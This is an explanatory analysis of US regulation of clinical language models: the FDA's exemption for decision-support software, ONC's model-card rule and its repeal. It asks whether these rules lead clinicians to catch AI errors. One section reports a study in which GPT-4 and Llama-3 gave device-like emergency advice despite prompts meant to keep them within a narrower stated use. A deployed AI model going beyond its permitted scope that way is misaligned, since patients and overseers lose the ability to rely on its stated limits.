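# Did Explanation Requirements for Clinical Language Models Produce Real Oversight?

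## What the rules ask for and how real oversight would be measured

Clinical language models are AI systems that read or write text for patient care. Older ones sort medical notes or flag phrases in them. Newer ones are mostly large language models, which learn to write fluently from very large collections of text. Hospitals use them to summarize records, draft letters and suggest diagnoses. They make mistakes, which read as smoothly as correct text.

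Regulators in the United States and Europe have asked that medical AI come with information that lets clinicians check its output. These explanation requirements are either a legal duty to supply the information or a condition that a developer must meet to stay exempt from stricter regulation. Both depend on human oversight, meaning review by a person who can notice a wrong output and change what happens as a result. Whether explanations produce this oversight is an empirical question, and it is pressing because many physicians already use AI. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey that put AI adoption among physicians at 81%.

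### What the models do

Summarising a chart is one common use. At UC San Diego Health, ten physicians tried a tool from Epic, a maker of health record software, that sends a patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4 and returns a summary. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that one cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart's outlet valve, as severe, but the summary listed it as moderate. A reader who never opened the cardiology note would have no reason to doubt the summary. Epic has kept extending such tools. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with one that pulls insights from patient records for office visits.

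Other models draft replies to patients. In the Dutch hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks and started from the AI's draft in 58% of them. One draft advised a patient with norovirus to wait until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks, before sending in a stool sample. The clinician's reply advised waiting four weeks and named the test the patient was due to have.

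A model can also suggest a diagnosis. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Most of the staff there are clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. An officer could press a button in the patient's record to send the de-identified visit notes to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, missing tests and treatment. The officer was free to ignore this advice.

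These jobs differ in a way that affects measurement. An officer who asks for advice has usually already written down a view of the patient, whereas a physician who opens a chart summary often has no view yet, because the summary is meant to help form one.

### Explaining an answer and documenting a model

In the rules, "explanation" has a broad meaning: any information that helps a person judge an output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) repeats the field's standard division between local explanations, which concern a single output, and global ones, which concern the whole model.

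For a language model, a local explanation is typically a written rationale, a set of cited sources, or highlighting on the input text. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, find weaknesses in all three. Developers get a rationale by asking the model to explain its reasoning, and the result often lacks factual grounding. Citations come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents, such as treatment guidelines, and writes an answer based on the passages it finds. A clinician can check the answer against the cited guideline, but the search can return the wrong passage, and the model can misstate what a passage says. Highlighting marks the words that most influenced the output. Mesinovic and colleagues judge that such methods fail on large language models, partly because the same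 input can produce a different output on the next run.

A global explanation is a document that describes the model's training data, how and on which patients the developer validated the model, and where it performs badly. The document is the same for every patient. An emergency physician could learn from it that nobody had tested the summariser on children, but not that one patient's summary had described severe stenosis as moderate.

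The rules require different kinds of explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some software on condition that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations, which suggests local explanation, meaning explanation of individual outputs. A US disclosure rule for health record software listed facts about the predictive tool as a whole, and European law requires some of each. A clinician can learn from a document about the model how wary to be in general, but catching a particular error takes information about that output or a good memory of the patient.

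### From a rule to a caught error

For an explanation requirement to protect a patient, several things have to happen in order. The developer must produce the information, and it must be accurate. For a rationale, accuracy means faithfulness: it must report what actually drove the output, not just sound plausible. Someone must then open the information, understand it well enough to see that the output is wrong, and change the decision, which also takes time and authority. Finally, the hospital or the vendor must learn of the error and fix its cause so that it does not affect later patients.

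Rules most directly affect the start of this chain, because an inspector can ask for a document and read it, but nobody checks whether a physician at the end of a shift clicks on a citation.

The final step, learning from feedback, can also fail unnoticed. In San Diego the vendor required a structured rating for every summary, and physicians rated 133 of 208 as positive. Yet some positively rated summaries also drew written criticism that the rating form couldn't capture. Those comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations (invented or erroneous content) five times. Kahl and colleagues add that missing information is harder to detect. Explanations are a weak remedy for it because a diagnosis that the model left out has no citation to check.

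### Catch rate and reliance

The most direct measure of oversight is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the human reviewer rejects or corrects. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance. A common cause is automation bias, first described by aviation researchers, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it or to miss what the machine misses. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

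AI suggestions can strongly influence clinicians' judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But the task involved images, and the researchers had simulated the AI and made it wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures do not carry over to a clinic. People also seem to defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

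The Kenyan study allows a catch rate from real practice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115. Officers fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of those, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48, which makes a catch rate of 42%. That number flatters them, perhaps. Across all the reviewed consultations, officers made no change in response to the model 62% of the time, so some of the 48 "catches" may have been officers who ignored the tool altogether. Officers who could tell good advice from bad should have set the harmful advice aside more often than the rest, and the figures lean the other way. (It may be that the model simply proposed more changes in those cases.)

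A catch rate on its own also rewards a reviewer who rejects everything, so Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures. For both, the person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Agreement from the start doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, so both measures exclude those cases, which leaves four possible outcomes.

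| Clinician's first answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of correct advice that clinicians adopt when they were wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that clinicians resist when they were right. As formulas:

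RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RSR is narrower than the catch rate. It leaves out cases where the clinician and the model made the same mistake, and it can't be calculated when a physician reads a summary without a prior view. Oversight of summaries and drafts therefore has to be measured by the catch rate.

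Researchers more often report plain accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found accuracy in 16 of them and RSR in nine. (Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, which is another reason for care in applying them to doctors.)

Accuracy can rise while RSR falls because the two reliance measures apply to groups of very different size. When a good model disagrees with the clinician, the model is usually right. Suppose the model is right in 200 disagreements and the clinician is right in 40. An explanation that makes clinicians more trusting might raise RAIR from 30% to 50%, which adds 40 correct decisions, and lower RSR from 70% to 20%, which adds 20 wrong ones. Accuracy improves overall, even though clinicians now resist the model's wrong advice in only 8 of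 the 40 cases.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give an extreme example using a hypothetical model that gives right advice on 70% of yes-or-no decisions. People who cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice follow half of it and are right half the time. One explanation makes them cautious, so they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right. A different explanation makes them trusting, so they follow 90% of the advice, and the 10% they reject is all right. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, even though the cautious people override all of the wrong advice and the trusting people override none of it.

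Real experiments have found milder versions of this. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the influential words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

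### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hospital's model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. That error rate is realistic. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* summarises a pilot study of AI-written visit notes in which 5.3% of 356 notes contained an error that could cause serious or imminent harm. Each probability below applies only to the wrong outputs left over from the row above.

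| Link | Invented probability | Wrong outputs left |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes an error | | 50 |
| The system produces an explanation | 90% | 45 |
| The explanation is accurate enough to expose the error | 80% | 36 |
| The clinician opens it | 50% | 18 |
| The clinician understands that the output is wrong | 2 in 3 | 12 |
| The clinician changes the decision | 75% | 9 |

Clinicians catch nine of the 50 errors, or 18%, even though no single step looks very bad. If they report a third of what they catch, the hospital learns of three errors in 1,000 outputs and may well conclude that its model is wrong 0.3% of the time.

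Suppose a new rule raises the probability that an explanation is produced from 90% to 100%. Clinicians would then catch ten errors instead of nine. If instead every clinician opened the explanation and the other probabilities stayed at their original values, they would catch 18. Because the probabilities multiply, the lowest one offers the most room for improvement, and a rule about producing explanations may not affect it.

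Average accuracy would hardly reflect any of this. Without review, 95% of the outputs are right. If clinicians catch nine errors and don't override any correct outputs, accuracy rises to 95.9%. Wrongly overriding 1% of the 950 correct outputs would cancel the whole gain.

The table also leaves out errors that clinicians would catch without an explanation. For example, a cardiologist who remembers the patient will spot the wrong grade of stenosis unaided. An explanation's contribution is the catch rate with it minus the catch rate without it, which can be negative.

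### Oversight and paperwork

Real oversight would therefore require clinicians to catch measurably more errors with the explanation than the same clinicians catch without it, when tested on outputs known to be wrong, and to do so without overturning many correct outputs. They would also need the time and power to act on what they see, and a way to report errors to someone who can change the system. Review sometimes works this well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Unlike the reader of a chart summary, a clinician who checks a note right after the conversation it records knows what it should contain.

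Paperwork here means anything that would look the same even if no errors were caught, such as a published model document, a citation link on the screen, a signature under the draft, or a policy that makes the clinician responsible.

Editing statistics are limited evidence of oversight because not every edit corrects an error. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses clinicians' edits of draft notes to improve the model, sorts those edits by type. Some catch mistakes by correcting factual errors or filling in omissions. Others trim accurate but needless detail, replace lay words with clinical terms or adjust how certain a statement sounds. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who started from a draft kept more than 10% of its text in only 43% of cases. They rewrote heavily, but the figure doesn't show whether the drafts contained errors or whether anyone noticed them. A test with known errors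 is better evidence because it measures how many errors clinicians catch. When Biro and colleagues ran such a test on AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

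## The FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation

The FDA's rule on explaining clinical software is a condition of an exemption. The agency regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and many devices need authorisation before they go on sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, so companies can sell it without applying to the FDA. To qualify, a company must intend its product to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, but the rule does not require anyone to run a test with known errors.

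### The four criteria

The agency explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document with dozens of worked examples. Software must meet all four criteria. Its maker must intend it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
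2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
3. to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

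Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs. A single potassium result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them remains a device. Criterion 3 limits the exemption to software for professionals, so software that advises patients is also a device. Most clinical language models read text and address clinicians, so their status tends to depend on how directive they are (Criterion 3) and whether clinicians can independently review the basis of their recommendations (Criterion 4).

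Criterion 4 is about the software's purpose, not how clinicians use it. A tool could meet the criterion even if every physician in a hospital accepted its advice unread, as long as its maker had supplied suitable information and had not promoted the tool as something to follow without thinking.

The company also judges for itself whether its product meets the exemption's criteria. Because an exempt product is not a device, no FDA reviewer has to examine the explanation before sale or check whether anyone uses it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can return a type of software to device regulation by formal order, on finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but someone has to notice the problem first.

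### What developers should supply

For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends four kinds of information.

| Information | Detail | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, intended professional user, intended patients | The product |
| Inputs | Which data the software needs, how to obtain them, why they matter, how good they must be | The product |
| Method, data and validation | A plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software | The product |
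| Patient-specific information | Relevant facts about this patient, plus knowns and unknowns such as missing or corrupted inputs | The single output |

The developer summarises the software's general approach, describes the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own, and reports the results of validation studies, including any groups in which performance was untested or highly variable. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

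The FDA's examples set a fairly high standard. One program that meets it suggests treatment options for kidney failure, names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's data fit their criteria and flags any expected input missing from the record. A program that fails suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer had trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and had described its purpose, users and outputs. But clinicians could not see which parts of the record it used, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables had most influenced the recommendation. Another failing program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

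These recommendations are not binding. The FDA defines "should" in its guidance as a suggestion, and developers may take another approach as long as clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations. The agency also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading clinicians. It addresses whether the information works in only one sentence, which states that developers may need to do usability testing in some cases. It does not specify which cases or what result would count as a pass.

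### Why urgent software fails

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet Criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its recommendation. An alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is therefore a device, and so is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a similar tool that predicts longer-term risk.

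The agency ties this to automation bias, which it argues increases when action is urgent because users cannot adequately consider other information. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. It is fair to criticize the FDA for citing so little evidence, but the paper's age matters less because later experiments have found automation bias in clinicians too.

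Shortage of time outside emergencies is a harder problem. A physician with forty messages to answer before going home is not making a time-critical decision in the FDA's sense, but may have no more time to open a guideline than a colleague in the emergency department. In each of its three examples of software that meets Criterion 4, the FDA states that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The exemption depends on that expectation, but developers do not have to show that professionals in the clinics that buy their product have that time and training.

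### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. It replaced that version on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment. On January 29, it corrected the new version by removing leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of Criterion 3.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives a single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3, so it is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
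| Time-critical decisions | Fail Criterion 3 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Account of the method | Algorithm logic or methods | The general approach, which could include logic or methods |
| Automation bias | Discussed under Criterion 3 | Discussed under Criterion 4 |

The first row shows the largest change. It rests on enforcement discretion, meaning that the software is still legally a device but the agency chooses not to apply the rules. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Under the old position, developers seemed to need a list of options for every case, even when good practice allowed only one, and a padded list does little to help a clinician.

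The FDA's new policy does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". For a fixed set of rules, a developer can settle that in advance with a panel of specialists, but a language model composes a new answer for each patient. If it names one diagnosis when three are plausible, that error puts the output outside the policy. The clinician would have to notice the error while seeing only one confident suggestion and no alternatives.

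The change to how developers must describe the method is subtler. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes it as giving developers more ways to satisfy Criterion 4, after some had doubted that makers of sophisticated AI could explain its logic to users at all. The statutory requirement has not changed, but the FDA now accepts less detail as meeting it.

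### Too strict or too loose

Critics in industry and politics have mostly argued that the FDA reads the exemption too narrowly. According to Covington, these critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said the 2022 guidance added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who worried that developers would deliberately limit generative AI tools to avoid costly device regulation. The statutory argument was somewhat persuasive against the old limit on urgent software, since Criterion 3 does not mention time. It is less persuasive against the new version, which places the limit under Criterion 4, a more natural place because independent review takes time.

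Gary Weissman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the university's health policy institute, Penn LDI, that neither "time critical emergency" nor "understanding the basis for the recommendations" has a clear definition. He also said that many of the guidance's assumptions are not necessarily evidence-based, including that clinicians cannot adequately review advice in an emergency. If nobody has measured when clinicians can review a recommendation, the FDA may be too strict about emergencies and too lenient in other situations.

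Others want the agency to act on products that patients use directly. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should be obliged to intervene. The FDA also interprets the definition of a device to include software that gives patients such recommendations. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview.

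### A language model that summarises a radiologist's findings

One example in the 2026 guidance closely resembles a language-model product. The software takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A clinician then reviews, revises and finalises the text.

The software passes Criterion 1 because it works from the radiologist's report. If it also analysed the scan to produce the findings, it would be a device. It passes Criterion 2 because the report and published guidelines are both medical information. If it based its recommendation on sources that nobody could verify as well understood and accepted, the FDA would also treat it as a device. Criterion 3 is the difficulty because the software makes one specific recommendation. Enforcement discretion covers that, assuming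 no other option is clinically appropriate.

The software still has to meet Criterion 4. Its purpose and inputs are easy to describe, but the data behind it are harder to describe if it runs on a general model. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represent their patients. A general model is trained on an enormous mixture of text, and the company selling the radiology product may have licensed the model from another firm without knowing what went into it. The company could still test the finished summariser on reports from several hospitals, count wrong recommendations by type of scan and patient group, and publish the results. This would answer the questions about validation fairly well but leave the one about training data open.

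For the item on logic, the FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach, so a sentence stating that a large language model wrote the summary from the findings and a named guideline might be enough. But the failed mammogram program suggests that more is necessary, because the FDA objected that clinicians could not see which variables had influenced the recommendation. The mention of "AI/ML techniques" is nearly all the guidance has on AI. Covington calls the guidance silent on the subject, and the FDA does not explain how an AI product could meet the criteria.

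*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that generative models cannot meet the condition if it is taken seriously. The actual basis of an output is a long series of probability calculations, which no clinician can usefully inspect. A rationale that the model writes afterwards is just more output. Citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a clinician can find this out only by looking up each source.

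This argument is strong against rationales but overstates what the law requires. The law refers to the basis for the recommendations, and a clinician can sometimes check that basis without knowing how the software arrived at the recommendation. If the summary recommends a repeat scan in six months and links to the guideline passage for a nodule of that size, the radiologist can compare the passage with the findings and decide. The radiologist also wrote those findings, so is likely to notice if the summary left one out. A family doctor who receives the finished report has neither advantage. Whether the software enables independent review therefore depends a good deal on who reads its output and when.

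The same reasoning sorts other language-model products, though not always cleanly.

| Product | Likely status under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and makes one guideline-based recommendation | Enforcement discretion, if it meets Criterion 4 |
| Drafts a radiology report from the X-ray itself | Device |
| Suggests several diagnoses to a clinician from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Exempt, if it meets Criterion 4 |
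| Reads the record and raises an alarm for sepsis | Device |
| Suggests diagnoses to patients | Device, subject to the FDA's other policies on enforcement |
| Drafts a visit note without recommending anything | Unclear, possibly administrative software |

The last row matters because much of the clinical use of language models is paperwork. Covington notes that the FDA has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, which would not have to meet the four criteria. This rule would not require such a tool to give clinicians an explanation, even though an error in a note can affect treatment just as a bad recommendation can.

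### Whether language models stay within the exemption

A conventional program, such as a drug-interaction checker, does only what its developer built it to do. A language model may diagnose chest pain if a user asks, even when its maker says it isn't intended for that.

Weissman and two colleagues tested this in a study published in March 2025. They wrote cases in which a clinician enters information about a patient, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition develops. They gave these cases to GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, with one or several examples of the kind of answer that would keep software outside device regulation. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, they ran every combination five times. Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, and they were especially likely to do so in time-critical cases.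 For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. However, both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter. Both of these are tasks for a trained clinician.

Both models are now old, and the cases were simulated, so the study does not establish how often a current hospital product would go beyond its stated use. The researchers also applied the 2022 guidance, and some of the single recommendations that counted as device-like then might now fall under enforcement discretion, though advice in emergencies would not. The result is best read as a reason to test, because a developer who relies on the exemption needs evidence that the model keeps to its stated use when users push it elsewhere, and the FDA will not request that evidence before sale.

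Weissman suggests three approaches. Developers could constrain outputs more tightly, as they already do to stop models from giving dangerous information. The FDA could create a way to authorise decision support that is not tied to a specific condition. Weissman thinks this would probably be easier, although nobody yet knows how to ensure safety over so broad a scope. Regulators could also treat models differently depending on whether clinicians or bystanders use them, since much of the emergency advice in the study was suitable for a bystander.

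### AI that the FDA does regulate as a device

The FDA's transparency expectations for AI that counts as a medical device resemble its recommendations for exempt software. In 2024 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine-learning devices, which call for clear information on intended use, development, performance, limitations and, where available, the model's logic. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle recommended similar content for applications and labelling, and offered a model card, a short standard summary, as one format. (A US rule on health record software once required something similar, called source attributes.) Like the recommendations for exempt software, the principles and the draft guidance do not bind developers, but a company applying for authorisation of a device must submit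 evidence to an FDA reviewer who can refuse the application.

A product regulated as a device gets an outside review, but that review seldom produces evidence that patients do better. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission. These figures do not measure whether clinicians catch the devices' mistakes.

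Generative models make the process even harder. In a summary of an earlier FDA paper, Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, notes that current quantitative tests may not be enough to ensure safe use, and that new qualitative methods could help describe a model's transparency and explainability. The FDA returned to the problem in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that expressly changes no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains its main proposals. The FDA would grade risk by how much the software does on its own and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. It would assess competence somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, first with benchmark tests and then with what it calls clinical confirmation, which might mean running the model silently alongside normal care or conducting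 a prospective study. The agency is considering the second stage because benchmarks can miss how users interact with a device. A second-stage study could also measure a catch rate, which the independent-review condition does not require.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's idea of voluntary master files for devices built on licensed models. The company behind a general model would give the FDA information that device makers could then cite in their applications. The agency would keep the files confidential. An FDA reviewer might learn things from them that the radiology company does not know, but the radiologist would still not have that information.

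*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the public submitted hundreds of comments. Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This position is hard to reconcile with Criterion 4, because the exemption relies on clinicians to judge each recommendation, while their own representatives doubt that clinicians are the right people to evaluate the software behind it.

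As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The agency came close that month when it cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the software's job as detecting and locating abnormalities. Products that write radiology reports are at an earlier regulatory stage. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers one from Aidoc, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in late November. Breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it is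 not permission to sell.

A few generative products can instead reach patients through an FDA pilot programme that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Most companies keep to uses that do not trigger device rules, such as administrative work or following up on established guidelines. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that companies will therefore keep to these uses until the FDA clarifies what it wants.

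## Model cards in electronic health records: the US disclosure rule and its repeal

The FDA's condition applies only to companies that want to stay exempt, but a second US agency made disclosure mandatory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Since January 2025 it has required certified products to offer a standard set of facts about each predictive tool their developer supplies. ONC calls these facts source attributes, and the full list is called an AI model card. On 28 October 2026 the agency published a repeal, which takes effect on 28 December. One reason it gave was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. The rule is the closest thing to a real-world test of mandatory disclosure for clinical AI, although it did not require anyone to count how many people read the cards.

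### What the cards contained

The requirement came from HTI-1, a rule that ONC proposed in April 2023 and published in final form in January 2024. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so nearly all of them use certified software. The government's announcement, reprinted in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used it. Developers did not have to offer predictive tools, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, but each one they offered needed a card.

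The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 attributes in nine groups.

| What the card covered | Attributes | Of these, developer could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
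| Steps taken to make the tool fair | 2 | 0 |
| How anyone tested it on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring over time | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

The 11 attributes that a developer could mark as unavailable include some that a buyer would most want: who tested the tool on external data, how well it did there, how it performs on the hospital's own patients, and whether it reduced deaths or shortened stays. A card could therefore comply in full without offering any evidence that the tool worked outside the data used to build it. ONC could hardly demand results from studies that nobody had done, and buyers could learn something from a visible gap, but the rule's strictest requirements applied to facts the developer already had.

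Developers also had to manage the risks of each tool they supplied by analysing its validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, reducing the risks they found, and controlling how they acquired and used data. Unlike the model card, this duty could protect patients even if nobody at a hospital read anything.

### Which tools needed a card

HTI-1 defined a predictive tool broadly. C&M Health Law's *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that supports decision-making using models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This includes a sepsis alarm and, on its face, a program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment.

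The definition does not exclude language models, which also learn relationships from training data. When ONC later proposed the repeal, it referred to transparency for "a predictive or generative AI application". A model that suggests diagnoses to a clinician easily fits the definition. A model that summarizes charts fits only if summarizing counts as analysis, which seems likely when the summary is meant to inform a decision. A model that drafts visit notes is a more doubtful case, because a note mainly records what has already happened.

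The attributes suited risk scores better than language models. For example, a developer had to state whether a tool used race, sex, language or date of birth as an input. The answer is useful for a score calculated from 40 variables, but a language model that reads whole notes takes in whatever they contain, so its developer would have to answer yes to nearly everything. These inputs can matter a good deal. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the repeal, describes a study led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, in which two language models recommended medication for a case of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder but omitted it when the case stated the patient's race. A list of inputs would not reveal that difference, which can only be found by running the same case with and without the patient's race.

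The rule required developers to describe the criteria that shaped the training data, which was not among the attributes they could mark as unavailable. For licensed general models, this raised the same difficulty as the FDA's condition does.

The biggest limit was that record developers had to supply a card only for tools they supplied as part of their certified product. If a hospital bought a sepsis model from another company and ran it through the record, the record software had to provide fields for the attributes, but nobody had to fill them in, even when the model's output appeared in clinicians' ordinary workflow. ONC had considered making the software flag missing attributes for such tools, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency's statement that it did not finalise this.

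### What anyone knows about supply and use

Documentation was poor before the rule. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 models with published reporting guidelines and found that the typical document covered fewer than half of the applicable items. What developers did report could also mislead. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at a Michigan health system. The model missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than Epic's own figures had suggested. Epic has since overhauled the model, so these results don't describe the current version, but they show that a hospital could fail to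 learn from a vendor how poorly a model performed.

Some hospitals were testing predictive models before the cards were introduced. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Among those hospitals, 79% had models from their record developer, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that had high operating margins or built their own models were more likely to test. Because the survey came before the cards, it provides a baseline but cannot show what they changed. It suggests that many hospitals relied on what vendors told them.

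There is little evidence about how the cards were completed or used. ONC's repeal proposal gives no figures on how many cards developers completed or how many attributes they marked as unavailable. The agency wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute. It also had no evidence that the cards had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local data.

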